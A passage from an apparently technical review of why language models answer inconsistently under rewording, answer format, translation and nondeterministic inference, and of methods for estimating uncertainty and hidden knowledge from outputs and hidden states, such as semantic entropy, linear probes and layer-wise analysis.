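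Responses to creative tasks also vary with wording. *AlienBench* (2026) asked GPT-6 Astra to describe an alien creature, using six wordings with ten responses each. Astra's novelty score ranged from 2.13 to 5.07. The highest score came from a wording that said the creature had "evolved" on its planet, which may have encouraged a different kind of description, so paraphrasing alone doesn't explain the range. The related model GPT-6 Luna scored only 2.27 with the same wording, below its best of 3.43.

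### Where two rewordings diverge

To answer a factual question, a model has to recognise the subject, retrieve the relevant fact and choose an output. When a model that processes text from left to right answers two wordings differently, the word order sometimes rules out the first step as the source of the difference. "Seinfeld premiered on" and "Seinfeld originally aired on" produce the same hidden states at "Seinfeld", apart from rounding, because later words can't affect earlier ones. Any difference in the answers must arise after the subject, as the model processes the rest of the prompt. This argument doesn't apply when the rewording comes before the subject.

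BERT reads in both directions, so rewording a prompt can change its hidden states at every position. Elazar and colleagues examined the last layer's hidden states at the position of the missing word. These mostly clustered by template rather than by subject, even for capital cities, where BERT-large's answers were highly consistent. In all but one of the models, the strength of this clustering had almost no correlation with consistency across relations. A hidden state can therefore vary a great deal with the wording without changing the answer.

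*Hallucination-R1* (2026) examined left-to-right models layer by layer on questions that they answered correctly in one wording and incorrectly in another. It used the logit lens to compare the log-probabilities of the right and wrong answers' first tokens. In three published examples, the model increasingly favoured the right answer in the later layers when given the original question, but shifted towards the wrong answer when given the paraphrase.

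This suggests a failure in choosing the output, but the method is biased toward that conclusion. The analysis includes only cases where the final answers differ, so the preferences have to separate by the last layer. The logit lens may also miss an earlier difference that isn't yet in a form the final readout can use.

Venkatesh asked Llama-3.2-3B to count the words in a list of ten, using five versions of the instruction. One version produced 14, two produced 8, and two produced the correct answer, 10. The 14 appeared late, at layer 26. Just before that layer, the logit lens gave 10 as the top number both for this version and for one that answered correctly. The layer applies the same function each time, so the hidden states entering it must already have differed in a way that the top number did not show.

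*PSF-Med* also found a possible earlier source of variation. An SAE feature at layer 17 of MedGemma 4B, about halfway through the network, correlated with how the prompt framed the question. Together, these results suggest that wording can affect processing well before the model's preference for an answer visibly changes. They don't establish whether inconsistent answers usually arise because the model fails to retrieve the right fact or because it chooses badly among the facts it retrieves. Researchers could test this by copying hidden states, one layer at a time, from a run where the wording succeeds into one where it fails, and checking which layers restore the correct answer.

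### Changing only the answer format

The evidence for a late difference is stronger when the question stays the same and only the form of the answer changes. In *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026) gave three models 60 patient descriptions and asked how urgently each patient needed care. The researchers asked for a free-text answer in one version. In the other, they added four options after the description and asked for a letter.

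Gemma 3 4B was right in 71.7% of cases when it answered in free text and 55.0% when it answered by letter. Gemma 3 12B did better by letter (81.7%) than in free text (71.7%). The layout of the options explains most of the 4B model's gap, since shuffling which letter stood for which option raised its accuracy by letter to 69.8%.

The researchers trained probes to identify emergencies from SAE features taken both while the model read the description and at the last token before its answer. The table shows the probes' AUROC.

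| Model | Description, letters | Description, free text | Before answer, letters | Before answer, free text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.954 | 0.962 | 0.871 | 0.879 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.993 | 0.994 | 0.836 | 0.796 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.525 | 0.485 |

The medical features the researchers had identified were inactive just before a multiple-choice answer. In the two Gemma models, over 91% of the direct influence on the answer letters' scores, ignoring sign, came from features that respond most strongly to the list of options. Fraile Navarro and colleagues conclude that the strongest evidence of the format effect appears near the point where the model chooses an answer.

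The probes add less support than they seem to. The options came after the description, so they could not affect its hidden states, which largely guarantees the close match between formats in the first two columns. Urgency became harder to read before both the free-text answers and the letters, by about the same amount, so this loss can't explain why the formats gave different results. Changing the features associated with the format in Gemma 3 4B altered at most 2 of 60 answers. The experiment shows that the difference arises after the description, but not which mechanism causes it.

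In *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026) used causal tests on models that evaluate text, comparing prompts that ask for a rating from 1 to 5 with prompts that ask for a label such as yes or no. To find the connections behind a rating, they ran the model on an original text and on one that deserved a different rating, and used gradients to estimate how much each connection contributed to the difference. They then ran the model on the second text with the top-ranked connections restored from the original run. In 21 of 25 combinations of model and task, restoring at most 200 connections recovered nearly all of the original judgment.

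The circuits for ratings and labels shared components in the middle and later layers, then separated. Feldhus and colleagues analysed 17 attention heads for judgments of grammar in Gemma 3 12B. Of these, 3 served both formats, 9 served only ratings and 5 served only labels. Rewording the instructions changed the rating circuits little, except when the researchers renamed the prompt's fields. They conclude that the underlying judgment is stable and that the inconsistency comes from turning it into a particular kind of answer.

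This account fits the circuits, but separate heads for separate formats don't by themselves show that those heads introduce errors, because any model needs some step that produces a number in one case and a word in the other. Some apparent inconsistencies may also reflect different thresholds for calling two sentences similar. In one example, Gemma 3 12B rated the similarity of two descriptions of a boy jumping into a lake at 3 out of 5, but answered "No" when asked whether they were similar. A judge who calls sentences similar only if they score above 3 could give both answers.

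### Translating the question

Translation changes almost every token of a question, yet multilingual models process much of it in a form shared across languages. Wang, Adel and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Lost in Multilinguality* with 2,619 facts and two models, LLaMA2-7B and BLOOM-560M. The cosine similarity between hidden states for the same question in English and another language rose to about 0.8 in the middle layers and fell again near the final layer.

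The researchers distinguished three stages in LLaMA2's processing. Around layer 9, hidden states for the same relation in two languages stayed similar while those for different relations diverged, which suggests that the model first identifies which relation the question asks about, such as a country's capital. The logit lens showed the correct answer rising in the ranking from about layer 12, both in English and in the question's language. From layer 28, it showed the English answer falling while its translation kept rising, as the model converted the answer into the question's language.

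Wang and colleagues then looked at questions that the models answered correctly in English but not in another language. On average, the correct answer still rose in the middle layers, but a wrong answer overtook it during the conversion. When the question about Canada's capital was in Chinese, LLaMA2 had "Ottawa" as an intermediate answer but wrote the Chinese word for Toronto.

As a remedy, they skipped the last layers and used a linear map to predict the final hidden state from an earlier one. They fitted one map per language, using questions the model had answered correctly. Average accuracy rose from 71.5% to 76.1% in LLaMA2 and from 43.2% to 51.7% in BLOOM, which supports the idea that the late layers cause some errors. But the net gain is only about 16% of LLaMA2's errors and 15% of BLOOM's. A better map might correct more of them, or many errors may begin in earlier layers.

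In *Paths Not Taken*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found evidence of earlier failures in Llama-3.2-3B. They gave the model prompts in several languages and used the logit lens to check whether the correct English answer appeared in the middle layers. The shares below follow from their figures.

| What happened | Share of prompts |
|---|---|
| The final answer was correct | 21.3% |
| The correct English answer appeared, but the final answer was wrong | 17.1% |
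| The correct English answer did not appear, and the final answer was wrong | 61.6% |

Failed conversion therefore accounts for about 22% of the errors, and failed retrieval for the other 78%. This differs from Wang and colleagues' result partly because they selected facts that the model knew in English, whereas the last row here can include facts that Llama doesn't know in any language.

Missing knowledge can't explain all the retrieval failures, though, because Lu and colleagues could repair some of them. They averaged hidden states from prompts with five worked examples and added the result at layer 3 when the model received a prompt without examples. The correct English answer then appeared more often. The added states also helped at an earlier step, when the word for the relation, such as "religion", reaches the last token. Without them, the word reached the last token in 43.3% of English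 prompts but only 32.7% of prompts in other languages.

A second change targeted the conversion. Llama translated single words much better when asked only to translate them than when it also had to recall a fact. Lu and colleagues took the average difference between its hidden states in the two tasks and added it at layer 21. When the correct English answer was present, the share of correct final answers rose from 39.6% to 67.7%. The two changes together raised accuracy by an average of 19 points across languages, which suggests that both retrieval and conversion cause errors. But putting five examples in the prompt worked better than adding their averaged hidden state.

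Training can also make answers more consistent across languages. In *PolyFact*, Von Rad, Arts and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning with rewards pooled over several languages. Their analysis links this training to less language-specific processing, but doesn't show that the reduction caused the gain in consistency. Further pretraining on parallel texts slightly helped monolingual models and harmed multilingual ones.

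### Running the identical prompt again

A model can write different text for the same prompt at temperature zero, because rounding makes its logits depend on the order of additions. For example, a computer evaluates (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ as 0, because rounding the first sum loses the 0.1, but it evaluates 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) as 0.1.

The order of the additions changes mainly because the number of requests on a server varies, and with it the size of the batch. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains that the batch size affects how the software splits long sums into blocks. A user's result can therefore depend on how many other people are using the server. Another popular explanation is that a graphics chip runs many calculations in parallel and adds the results in whatever order they finish. Thinking Machines rejected this explanation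 in 2025, noting that a typical run of a language model usually contains no additions of that kind (quoted in Willison, 2025).

In a test by Thinking Machines, 1,000 runs of the same prompt produced 80 different texts. Some of these may have given the same answer, since a single changed word makes two texts distinct. The company then replaced the routines for matrix multiplication, attention and normalisation with versions that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all the outputs matched. Full determinism adds an overhead of about 34%.

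Rounding matters most when two tokens are nearly tied. Suppose the top two tokens have logits of 8.01 and 8.00, and a different order of addition lowers the first by 0.02. The second token now has the higher logit. If the logits had been 9 and 8, the same shift would not have changed the output. This is why the changed tokens in the batching experiment by Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty all came from near-ties.

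The top token changed at only 0.19% of steps in that experiment, but a long reply has many steps. If this rate applied independently to every token, a 500-token reply would have a 61% chance of at least one change. After a change, the model continues from different text, so one changed word can lead to different sentences.

Rewording a prompt can shift the logits much more than rounding does, so it can change the answer even when the leading option is too far ahead for rounding to matter. Making the additions repeatable keeps the answer to one exact prompt the same, but the model may still answer differently when the question is reworded.

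## Estimating uncertainty from outputs and from hidden states

Repeating or rewording a question can reveal that an answer is unreliable, but a user who sees only one answer needs some other warning. Researchers therefore try to give each answer an uncertainty score that is high when the answer is likely to be wrong. They compute the score from the outputs of one or more networks, from hidden states, or from both.

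### Ensembles and the entropy formula

In an ensemble of separately trained networks, each network m gives an input its own probabilities p_m, and the ensemble's prediction is their average, p̄. Entropy, H(p) = −Σ p_c log₂ p_c, measures how widely a prediction spreads its probability over the classes c. It is 0 bits when one class has all the probability and 1 bit when two classes have half each. The entropy of the ensemble's prediction is the sum of two parts:

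H(p̄) = average of H(p_m) + I.

The first part, the expected entropy, is the average uncertainty of the individual networks. The remainder, I, is the mutual information between the answer and the choice of network. It is zero when all the networks give the same probabilities, and it grows as those probabilities diverge. The table shows three ensembles of two networks choosing between classes A and B, with entropies in bits.

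| Network 1 (A/B) | Network 2 (A/B) | Total entropy | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 50/50 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 99/1 | 1/99 | 1 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| 99/1 | 99/1 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 |

The top two ensembles both make an average prediction of 50/50. In one, every network predicts 50/50, and the networks may have learned that the input is ambiguous. In the other, the networks confidently contradict each other, so they have evidently not learned enough to determine the right prediction. For this reason, expected entropy is often called aleatoric uncertainty, and mutual information is often called epistemic uncertainty.

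These names are accurate only if each network's probabilities reflect the real ambiguity of the input and the networks differ in all the ways that the training data leave open. Both assumptions can fail, so researchers dispute whether the formula separates the two kinds of uncertainty. Kang and colleagues found that predictions on unfamiliar images tend to move towards the best constant guess. If every network in an ensemble gives ten classes 10% each, the total uncertainty is 3.32 bits and the mutual information is zero, so the formula counts all of the uncertainty as aleatoric, although training on such images could remove it. Networks can also make the same mistake. If both give A 99% when the answer is B, every term in the formula is small.

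Adding more networks would not solve the problem. Suppose the training data contain nothing relevant to an input, and a very large ensemble reflects this by giving A every probability from 0 to 1 equally often. The average prediction is 50/50, so the total entropy is 1 bit. The expected entropy is 1/(2 ln 2) ≈ 0.72 bits, so the formula attributes 72% of the uncertainty to the input, even though the networks have learned nothing about it. The mutual information is only 0.28 bits, which is less than for the two networks at 99/1 and 1/99, even though those two rule out every probability in between.

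Ensembles also require a lot of computation. In *Revisiting Hallucination Detection with Effective Rank-Based Uncertainty*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) call them computationally impractical for language models with billions of parameters. Most methods for language models use a single network instead.

### Calibration and ranking

A confidence score is calibrated if answers with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time, and likewise at every other level. To check this, researchers usually sort answers into ten bins by confidence and compute the expected calibration error,

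ECE = Σ_b (n_b/n) |accuracy_b − confidence_b|,

where bin b contains n_b of the n answers. Suppose a model gives 60 answers with 90% confidence, of which 45 are right, and 40 answers with 60% confidence, of which 24 are right. The first group is 15 points overconfident and the second is exactly calibrated, so the error is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09.

A calibrated score can still be useless for finding errors. Eusebi, Herzog and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories* that a constant score equal to the model's accuracy has no calibration error but cannot rank answers. For example, if a model is 69% accurate, a score of 69% for every answer would be perfectly calibrated, with an AUROC of 0.5.

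Temperature scaling recalibrates a network by fitting its softmax temperature to labelled examples. This can correct a general tendency to be overconfident, but a right and a wrong answer with the same logits will still have the same confidence after scaling.

The Brier score reflects both properties. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. If every answer is given the same confidence, equal to the overall accuracy a, the Brier score is a(1 − a).

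### Semantic entropy

A language model can express one answer in many ways, so the entropy over its texts can be high even when all the texts agree. Semantic entropy, introduced by Kuhn, Farquhar and colleagues, measures the spread over meanings instead:

1. The model answers the question several times at a temperature above zero.
2. A second model, trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, compares the answers.
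3. The program groups answers that mean the same thing.
4. It estimates the probability of each group, either from the share of answers in it or with the model's token probabilities as well.
5. It computes the entropy over the groups.

If ten differently worded answers all name Paris, the entropy over texts is log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits, but the semantic entropy is zero. If six answers to a question about Australia's capital name Canberra, three name Sydney and one names Melbourne, the semantic entropy is 1.30 bits.

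The method cannot detect an error that the model repeats. Ten answers naming Sydney also have a semantic entropy of zero, and grouping them differently would not help because they all agree. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a model can give false answers with low uncertainty, for example when it has learned something wrong or outdated. Such errors can be common on hard questions, as they were for GPT-4.1 in Ding's experiment.

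Wang and colleagues measure the spread in hidden states instead. They sample ten answers, take the middle layer's hidden state at the last token of each, and put these vectors into a matrix with singular values σ_i. They divide each singular value by the total to get shares p_i, and compute the effective rank, exp(−Σ p_i ln p_i). The effective rank is 1 if all ten vectors point in the same direction, and 10 if they are equally long and at right angles to each other. This method needs no second model to compare the answers' meanings.

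Effective rank detected wrong answers about as well as semantic entropy. Averaged over four sets of questions, its AUROC was 0.764 in Llama 2 7B, 0.755 in Llama 2 13B and 0.777 in Mistral 7B, compared with 0.759, 0.750 and 0.774 for semantic entropy. When a model repeats an answer, its hidden states are usually similar each time, so effective rank probably misses many of the same errors as semantic entropy.

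Differences this small might disappear with better labels. Wang and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it shared enough words, in the right order, with a reference answer. In *From Signals to Transfer*, Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared this kind of label with human judgments. The two agreed on 85% of answers to TriviaQA, which Wang and colleagues also used, but on only 55% of answers to SciQ, a set of science questions. Labels from a language model agreed with the human judgments on 98% of TriviaQA answers and 94% of SciQ answers.

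### Training a probe to predict errors

A probe can estimate uncertainty from a single answer, but it needs training examples. The researcher gives a model questions with known answers, labels each response right or wrong, and fits a linear probe to predict these labels from the model's hidden states.

A probe can use the hidden state from the end of the answer or the end of the question. At the end of the question, it estimates whether the model will answer correctly before the model has written anything. Kadavath and colleagues named their estimate P(IK), the "probability that I know". A probe can also be trained to predict semantic entropy instead of correctness. This training requires no reference answers, and the trained probe can estimate uncertainty without sampling multiple answers. But an error that the model repeats across samples has low semantic entropy, so the probe learns to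 treat it as certain.

*Can Linear Probes Measure LLM Uncertainty?* (Dakhmouche, Letellier and Gorji, 2025) compared probes with two output-based scores: the softmax probability of the chosen option on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and semantic entropy on TriviaQA. The table shows AUROC.

| Model | MMLU, softmax | MMLU, hidden state | TriviaQA, semantic entropy | TriviaQA, probe |
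|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.809 | 0.811 | 0.829 | 0.877 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.650 | 0.829 | 0.791 | 0.896 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.791 | 0.795 | 0.835 | 0.884 |
| SmolLM3 3B | 0.743 | 0.769 | 0.813 | 0.871 |

On MMLU, the probe helps a lot when the softmax probability is a poor guide, as in Qwen3, but hardly at all in Llama and Ministral. The TriviaQA comparison favours the probe because the probe learned from labelled examples, which semantic entropy doesn't use, and because the model had to evaluate its own answer before the researchers read its activations. Dakhmouche and colleagues also built a more elaborate method that models how each layer's activations depend on the previous layer's, but it improved on the raw hidden states by at most 0.001.

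Srey and colleagues found a similar advantage for simple probes when they compared 19 kinds of probe input across seven datasets and five models. Linear probes on the final hidden state had an average AUROC of 0.819 on new questions from the same dataset, compared with 0.572 for probes that received only the average top-token probability. A few hundred labelled answers gave most of the benefit. However, the hidden-state probes were poorly calibrated, with an average ECE of 0.216, so their scores ranked answers well but were unreliable as probabilities.

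The probes also generally had more trouble telling right answers from wrong ones when the prompt asked for one sentence of reasoning before the answer, even though this did not reduce the model's accuracy. Srey and colleagues suggest that a short explanation adds formulaic words that carry little information about correctness.

### New tasks, topics and languages

A probe may learn to recognise which questions in its training set were difficult in a way that may be useless on other datasets. To test this, Srey and colleagues trained probes on one dataset and applied them to others. They sorted the datasets into short-answer, yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions. The table shows average AUROC for Qwen3-8B.

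| Input to the probe | New dataset, same kind of question | Different kind of question |
|---|---|---|
| Share of attention going to the prompt | 0.821 | 0.547 |
| Final hidden state | 0.792 | 0.603 |
| Hidden states averaged over layers and tokens | 0.797 | 0.640 |
| Variation across layers and output entropy | 0.760 | 0.746 |

The last input consists of three numbers: how much the hidden state's direction varies across layers, how far the layers' hidden states spread out, and the average entropy of the next-token probabilities. A full hidden state has thousands of numbers, which also contain information about topic and format, so a probe can more easily learn something specific to one dataset.

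That explanation is plausible, but the last row may be less stable than it looks. The two measures of variation were unreliable on their own. Probes trained on different datasets sometimes ranked the same answers in almost opposite orders, because high values went with right answers in one dataset and wrong answers in another. With Gemma 3 12B, the ranking of the inputs also changed substantially.

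Long texts were harder still. Srey and colleagues asked models to write about people, books, cities and other subjects, then had another model split the texts into single factual claims. They trained a probe on Qwen3-8B's final hidden states for 256 claims from biographies. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.782 on claims from similar biographies, but averaged 0.620 on eight other sets. The entropy of Qwen's output probabilities, which required no training, reached 0.669 on the biographies and 0.682 on the other sets. Entropy may therefore be the better choice when it isn't known which topics users will ask about.

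Probes trained on all seven short-answer datasets remained competitive with untrained scores on these texts, though the best method depended on the model and subject. The probes could also work when the hidden states came from a different model reading the finished text, which helps when the first model's hidden states are private. But the second model has no access to the first model's uncertainty, so part of what such a probe detects must be a property of the text, such as how plausible the claim is.

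*CrossHallu* (Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman, 2026) tested how well a detector transfers between English and Arabic, using 772 questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. The detector's inputs were the differences between hidden states a few layers apart, similar measures for attention, and statistics of the token probabilities. The table shows AUROC, with the training language before the arrow and the test language after it.

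| Model | English → English | Arabic → Arabic | English → Arabic | Arabic → English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allam | 0.699 | 0.647 | 0.507 | 0.573 |
| Silma | 0.700 | 0.789 | 0.433 | 0.439 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.673 | 0.776 | 0.780 | 0.660 |
| Ministral | 0.715 | 0.794 | 0.634 | 0.664 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.698 | 0.706 | 0.667 | 0.597 |
| Aya | 0.829 | 0.760 | 0.734 | 0.573 |

The detector for Phi-4-mini did as well on Arabic after English training as after Arabic training, although Alansari and colleagues say that changing the language lowers performance in every model. In Silma, which its developers optimised for Arabic, the transferred detector did worse than chance. For most of the models, some information in these features carries over between languages. The researchers made transfer easier by rescaling each language's features separately, using the test set's own distribution, which would not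 be possible for a detector that received one question at a time.

For Phi-4-mini, a detector trained on Arabic TruthfulQA had a higher AUROC on HalluScore, another set of Arabic questions, than one trained on HalluScore itself (0.718 compared with 0.570). This is weak evidence that training on a different dataset works better, because the other published scores imply that Phi-4-mini answered only about nine of the 206 HalluScore test questions correctly. An AUROC based on nine correct answers can change a lot by chance, and a training set with equally few correct answers gives a detector little to learn from.

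### Training data that is too easy

The opposite imbalance is a problem for capable models. If a model answers nearly every training question correctly, a probe has few errors to learn from and may learn to predict success for every question. Hager, Zeng and Andrews (2026), in *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models*, created this situation with 1,000 easy science and common-sense questions that their models answered with over 90% accuracy. They then tested the probes on GPQA Diamond.

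Llama 3.1 8B answered 24.7% of the GPQA questions correctly. A probe on its hidden state at the end of the question had an ECE of 0.728, which implies an average confidence of about 97%. The probe's AUROC was 0.550, so it was barely better than chance at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

Hager and colleagues address this by training the probe on a damaged copy of the model and using it on the original. They tried damaging the copy with dropout, which disrupts the attention blocks at random, and with unlearning, which adjusts the weights to make the correct answers to the easy questions less likely. Both methods make the copy fail on easy questions, so the probe gets examples of errors without anyone having to write hard questions. The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B, using the hidden state at the end of the answer. ARC-Easy is a set of school science questions that the model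 answers with 93% accuracy.

| Training data for the probe | GPQA, Brier | GPQA, AUROC | GPQA, ECE | ARC-Easy, ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.494 | 0.685 | 0.551 | 0.054 |
| Copy with unlearning | 0.320 | 0.532 | 0.306 | 0.066 |
| Copy with dropout | 0.227 | 0.624 | 0.179 | 0.199 |

The improvement on hard questions is mostly in calibration. Dropout improved the Brier score in eleven of the twelve combinations of model, hard test and position, but lowered the AUROC in six. Here, it made the probe worse at picking out wrong answers. A constant score of 24.7% would have had a Brier score of 0.186 on GPQA, better than any of these probes, although choosing that constant would require knowing the model's accuracy. Dropout also made the probe worse calibrated on easy questions. Damaging the model therefore seems to lower the probe's confidence in general more than it helps the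 probe find particular errors.

Ambiguous or unanswerable questions can also make a model uncertain. Hager and colleagues report that training a probe on this kind of uncertainty did not help it recognise epistemic uncertainty. The hidden states may therefore differ between the two kinds of uncertainty, though this could reflect differences in the questions themselves.

### Confidence across layers

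The probes above mostly use a hidden state at one point, but researchers have also looked for uncertainty in how the answer develops from layer to layer. In *On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics*, Kim, Yoo and Oh (2025) found that this development differed surprisingly little between right and wrong answers. They gave five language models multiple-choice questions from 11 datasets and used the tuned lens to estimate the probability of each option after every layer. The tuned lens is a version of the logit lens that first applies a fitted correction to each layer's hidden state.

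On average, the probability of the model's final answer stayed low for many layers and then rose abruptly. It rose at about the same layers whether the answer was right or wrong, but stayed somewhat lower afterwards for wrong answers. Kim and colleagues conclude that models tend to commit to an answer at particular layers, largely regardless of uncertainty.

Their own correlations are less clear-cut. For each question, they recorded the layer after which the model's top option no longer changed. In 81 of the 85 combinations of model and dataset in their table, wrong answers correlated with a later layer. Most of these correlations were weak, but 27 exceeded 0.3 and the largest was 0.48. The paper's text reports slightly more positive correlations, and more weak ones, than the table shows.

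Eusebi and colleagues, by contrast, found that the path through the layers predicts errors better than the softmax probability does. They recorded the vector m_ℓ that the MLP block in each layer ℓ adds to the hidden state at the end of the prompt. The sum of these vectors up to layer ℓ, written s_ℓ, traces a path. They described it with measures such as these:

- cos(m_ℓ, s_{ℓ−1}), which is negative when a layer works against what earlier layers have added
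- cos(m_ℓ, s_L), which shows whether the update points towards the end of the path at the last layer, L
- ‖s_ℓ‖ / Σ_{k≤ℓ} ‖m_k‖, which is 1 for a straight path and close to zero when the updates mostly cancel.

A sparse linear probe combined these measures from all layers with the softmax probability. Eusebi and colleagues evaluated the probe by ranking answers from most to least confident, computing the error rate among the top one, the top two and so on, and averaging these rates. If four ranked answers are right, right, wrong and right, the rates are 0, 0, 1/3 and 1/4, which average 0.146. If the wrong answer is ranked last instead, the average falls to 0.063.

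The probe had a lower average than the softmax probability in 41 of 45 combinations of nine models and five datasets. The largest improvement was 0.218, for Llama 3.2 3B on MMLU, but the improvement was below 0.01 in many cases where the softmax probability already worked well. Part of the advantage may come from training the probe on thousands of labelled questions from each dataset, which the softmax probability did not use. But Eusebi and colleagues also report that right and wrong answers with the same softmax probability followed different paths, so the path contains information that the final probability lacks.

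The measurements in the two studies don't conflict, because a layer can change the path without changing the probabilities. Suppose the difference between two options' scores depends only on the first coordinate of the hidden state. One question produces the updates (1, 0) and (1, 0), and another produces (1, 3) and (1, −3). Starting from (0, 0), the first coordinate is 1 and then 2 for both questions, so the probabilities match after every layer. But the first path is straight, with a ratio of 1, while the second is indirect, with a ratio of 2/(2√10) ≈ 0.32. Eusebi and colleagues' measures detect this difference, but the lens doesn't.

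A probe can also combine differences that are too small to notice in a plot of averages. If right and wrong answers differ by 0.3 standard deviations on one normally distributed measure, that measure has an AUROC of only 0.58. Thirty independent measures of this quality would together reach 0.88. Measures from neighbouring layers are not independent, so the real gain is smaller. Still, similar average curves do not rule out an accurate detector. The path results do contradict the broader conclusion that uncertainty leaves the computation unaffected.

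Summarizing a hidden state's path through the layers can easily lose information. Srey and colleagues tested two scores that each reduce the changes between layers to one number, and their average AUROCs were only 0.551 and 0.535. *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (2026) argues that even the movement between layers does not fully determine the computation. Two inputs can undergo the same updates from different starting points, so its method also uses the hidden state's position at selected layers.

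### Steering at uncertain points

The results so far are correlations, so a probe may detect uncertainty that the model never uses. Researchers can test whether hidden states affect how settled an answer is by intervening on them, and a long chain of reasoning has many points where they can do this. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) measured how the probabilities of different final answers change as the model adds each token. In GPT-3.5, a single token sometimes switched the model from low to high confidence in one answer. A model can therefore be confident at the end of a text even though the outcome was uncertain a few words earlier.

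In *Are language models aware of the road not taken?*, Zur, Bigelow and colleagues changed hidden states during such reasoning. They found a clear correlation between a model's uncertainty at a token and how easily an intervention there could steer it. Hidden states also predicted the distribution of final answers the model could still reach. They conclude that interventions work best before the model has committed to an answer, and that models implicitly represent the alternatives.

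The steering result is weaker evidence for such a representation than the prediction result. Suppose an intervention raises the logit margin between two answers by 0.5. If the two answers were tied, the probability of the favoured one rises from 50% to 62%. If the favoured answer already led by 3, the rise is only from 95% to 97%. Uncertain points would therefore be easier to steer even if no part of the hidden state represented uncertainty as such. A more specific test would change the hidden state only along the direction that an uncertainty probe uses, and check whether the model's sampled answers become more varied while its preferred answer stays the same.

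## Correct information in the hidden states behind a wrong answer

A probe can predict that an answer is wrong without any information about which answer is right. Some researchers make the stronger claim that a model's hidden states can favour the correct answer even when its output is wrong. If so, some errors arise when the model turns its hidden states into words, and developers might fix them without teaching the model anything new. To test the claim, researchers need to define what counts as knowledge in a model and check how much of it is already in the output probabilities.

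### Knowledge as a ranking of answers

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, define a model's knowledge of a fact relative to a method of scoring answers. They take every pair of one correct and one plausible but incorrect answer to a question and count how often the correct one scores higher:

K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all pairs).

Knowledge is external if the scores use only the model's token probabilities, and internal if they also use its hidden states. A model has hidden knowledge if some internal score gives a higher average K than every external score.

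The experiment covered Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B, with about 1,700 questions for each. The questions asked about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, facts that are hard to guess. Each model gave one greedy answer and 1,000 answers sampled at a temperature of 1. In 64% of cases the reference answer was not among these answers, so the researchers added it. A larger model from another family judged which answers were correct.

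The three external scores were the probability of generating the answer, that probability adjusted for length, and P(True), the probability that the model calls the answer correct when asked to check it. The internal score came from a linear probe on the hidden state after the question and answer. The table shows Gemma's scores for six answers to "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a Volvo bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same name.

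| Answer | Correct | Probability of generating it | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | ≈0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | ≈0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | no | ≈0 | ≈0 | 0.002 |
| **Pairs ranked correctly** | | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

The probe ranks both correct answers above all four wrong ones, but it scores every answer below 0.5, so it would classify them all as wrong at the usual cutoff. This doesn't affect K, which depends only on the order of the scores.

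The probe had a higher average K than any external score for all three models and all four kinds of question. The average relative gap was 40%, equivalent to ranking 70% of pairs correctly instead of 50%. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama, which implies about 49% for Mistral. P(True) was always the best external score, so the models were better at checking answers than at generating them.

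### Correct answers that the model never generates

On 56% of the questions, none of a model's 1,000 sampled answers was correct. The probe ranked the added reference answer above every wrong candidate on only about a sixth of these, or 9% of all questions. The 9% figure fell to 7.2% when Gekhman and colleagues counted only cases where the model also gave the reference answer a probability below 1%.

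This limits what developers can gain by sampling many answers and keeping the best one. Greedy answers were right 21.2% of the time on average, and choosing the sample with the highest probe score raised accuracy to 23.7%. Adding the reference answer to the candidates raised it to 32.0%, but this requires already knowing the answer. At least one sample was correct for 44.3% of the questions, so the probe chose a wrong answer on nearly half the questions where a correct one was available.

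Sometimes the right answer ranks just below the one the model gives. In *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for it among the highest-scoring tokens. On questions from the database DBpedia, Llama 3 8B's top token matched the right answer 17.2% of the time, and at least one of its top five did 57.9% of the time. The second figure is probably too high, because a token counts as a match if it shares three consecutive characters with the answer, as "the" does with "Netherlands".

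Tao and colleagues' experiment on the reply "unsure", which the prompt allowed, is more convincing. When they blocked the tokens for this reply, Llama 3 70B's accuracy on the most popular DBpedia entities rose from 11.2% to 23.0%. On the questions it newly got right, the model had ranked the correct answer above other answers but below "unsure". Blocking "unsure" also forces the model to guess when it has no useful information, so wrong answers increase too.

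### A good ranking with a bad cutoff

In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) argue that much of what researchers call hidden knowledge is already in the model's logits. They asked Qwen3-0.6B, a very small language model, whether a possible conclusion followed from a list of premises. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid, and the other half contained a single change that made them invalid. The model answered YES every time, so its accuracy was 50%.

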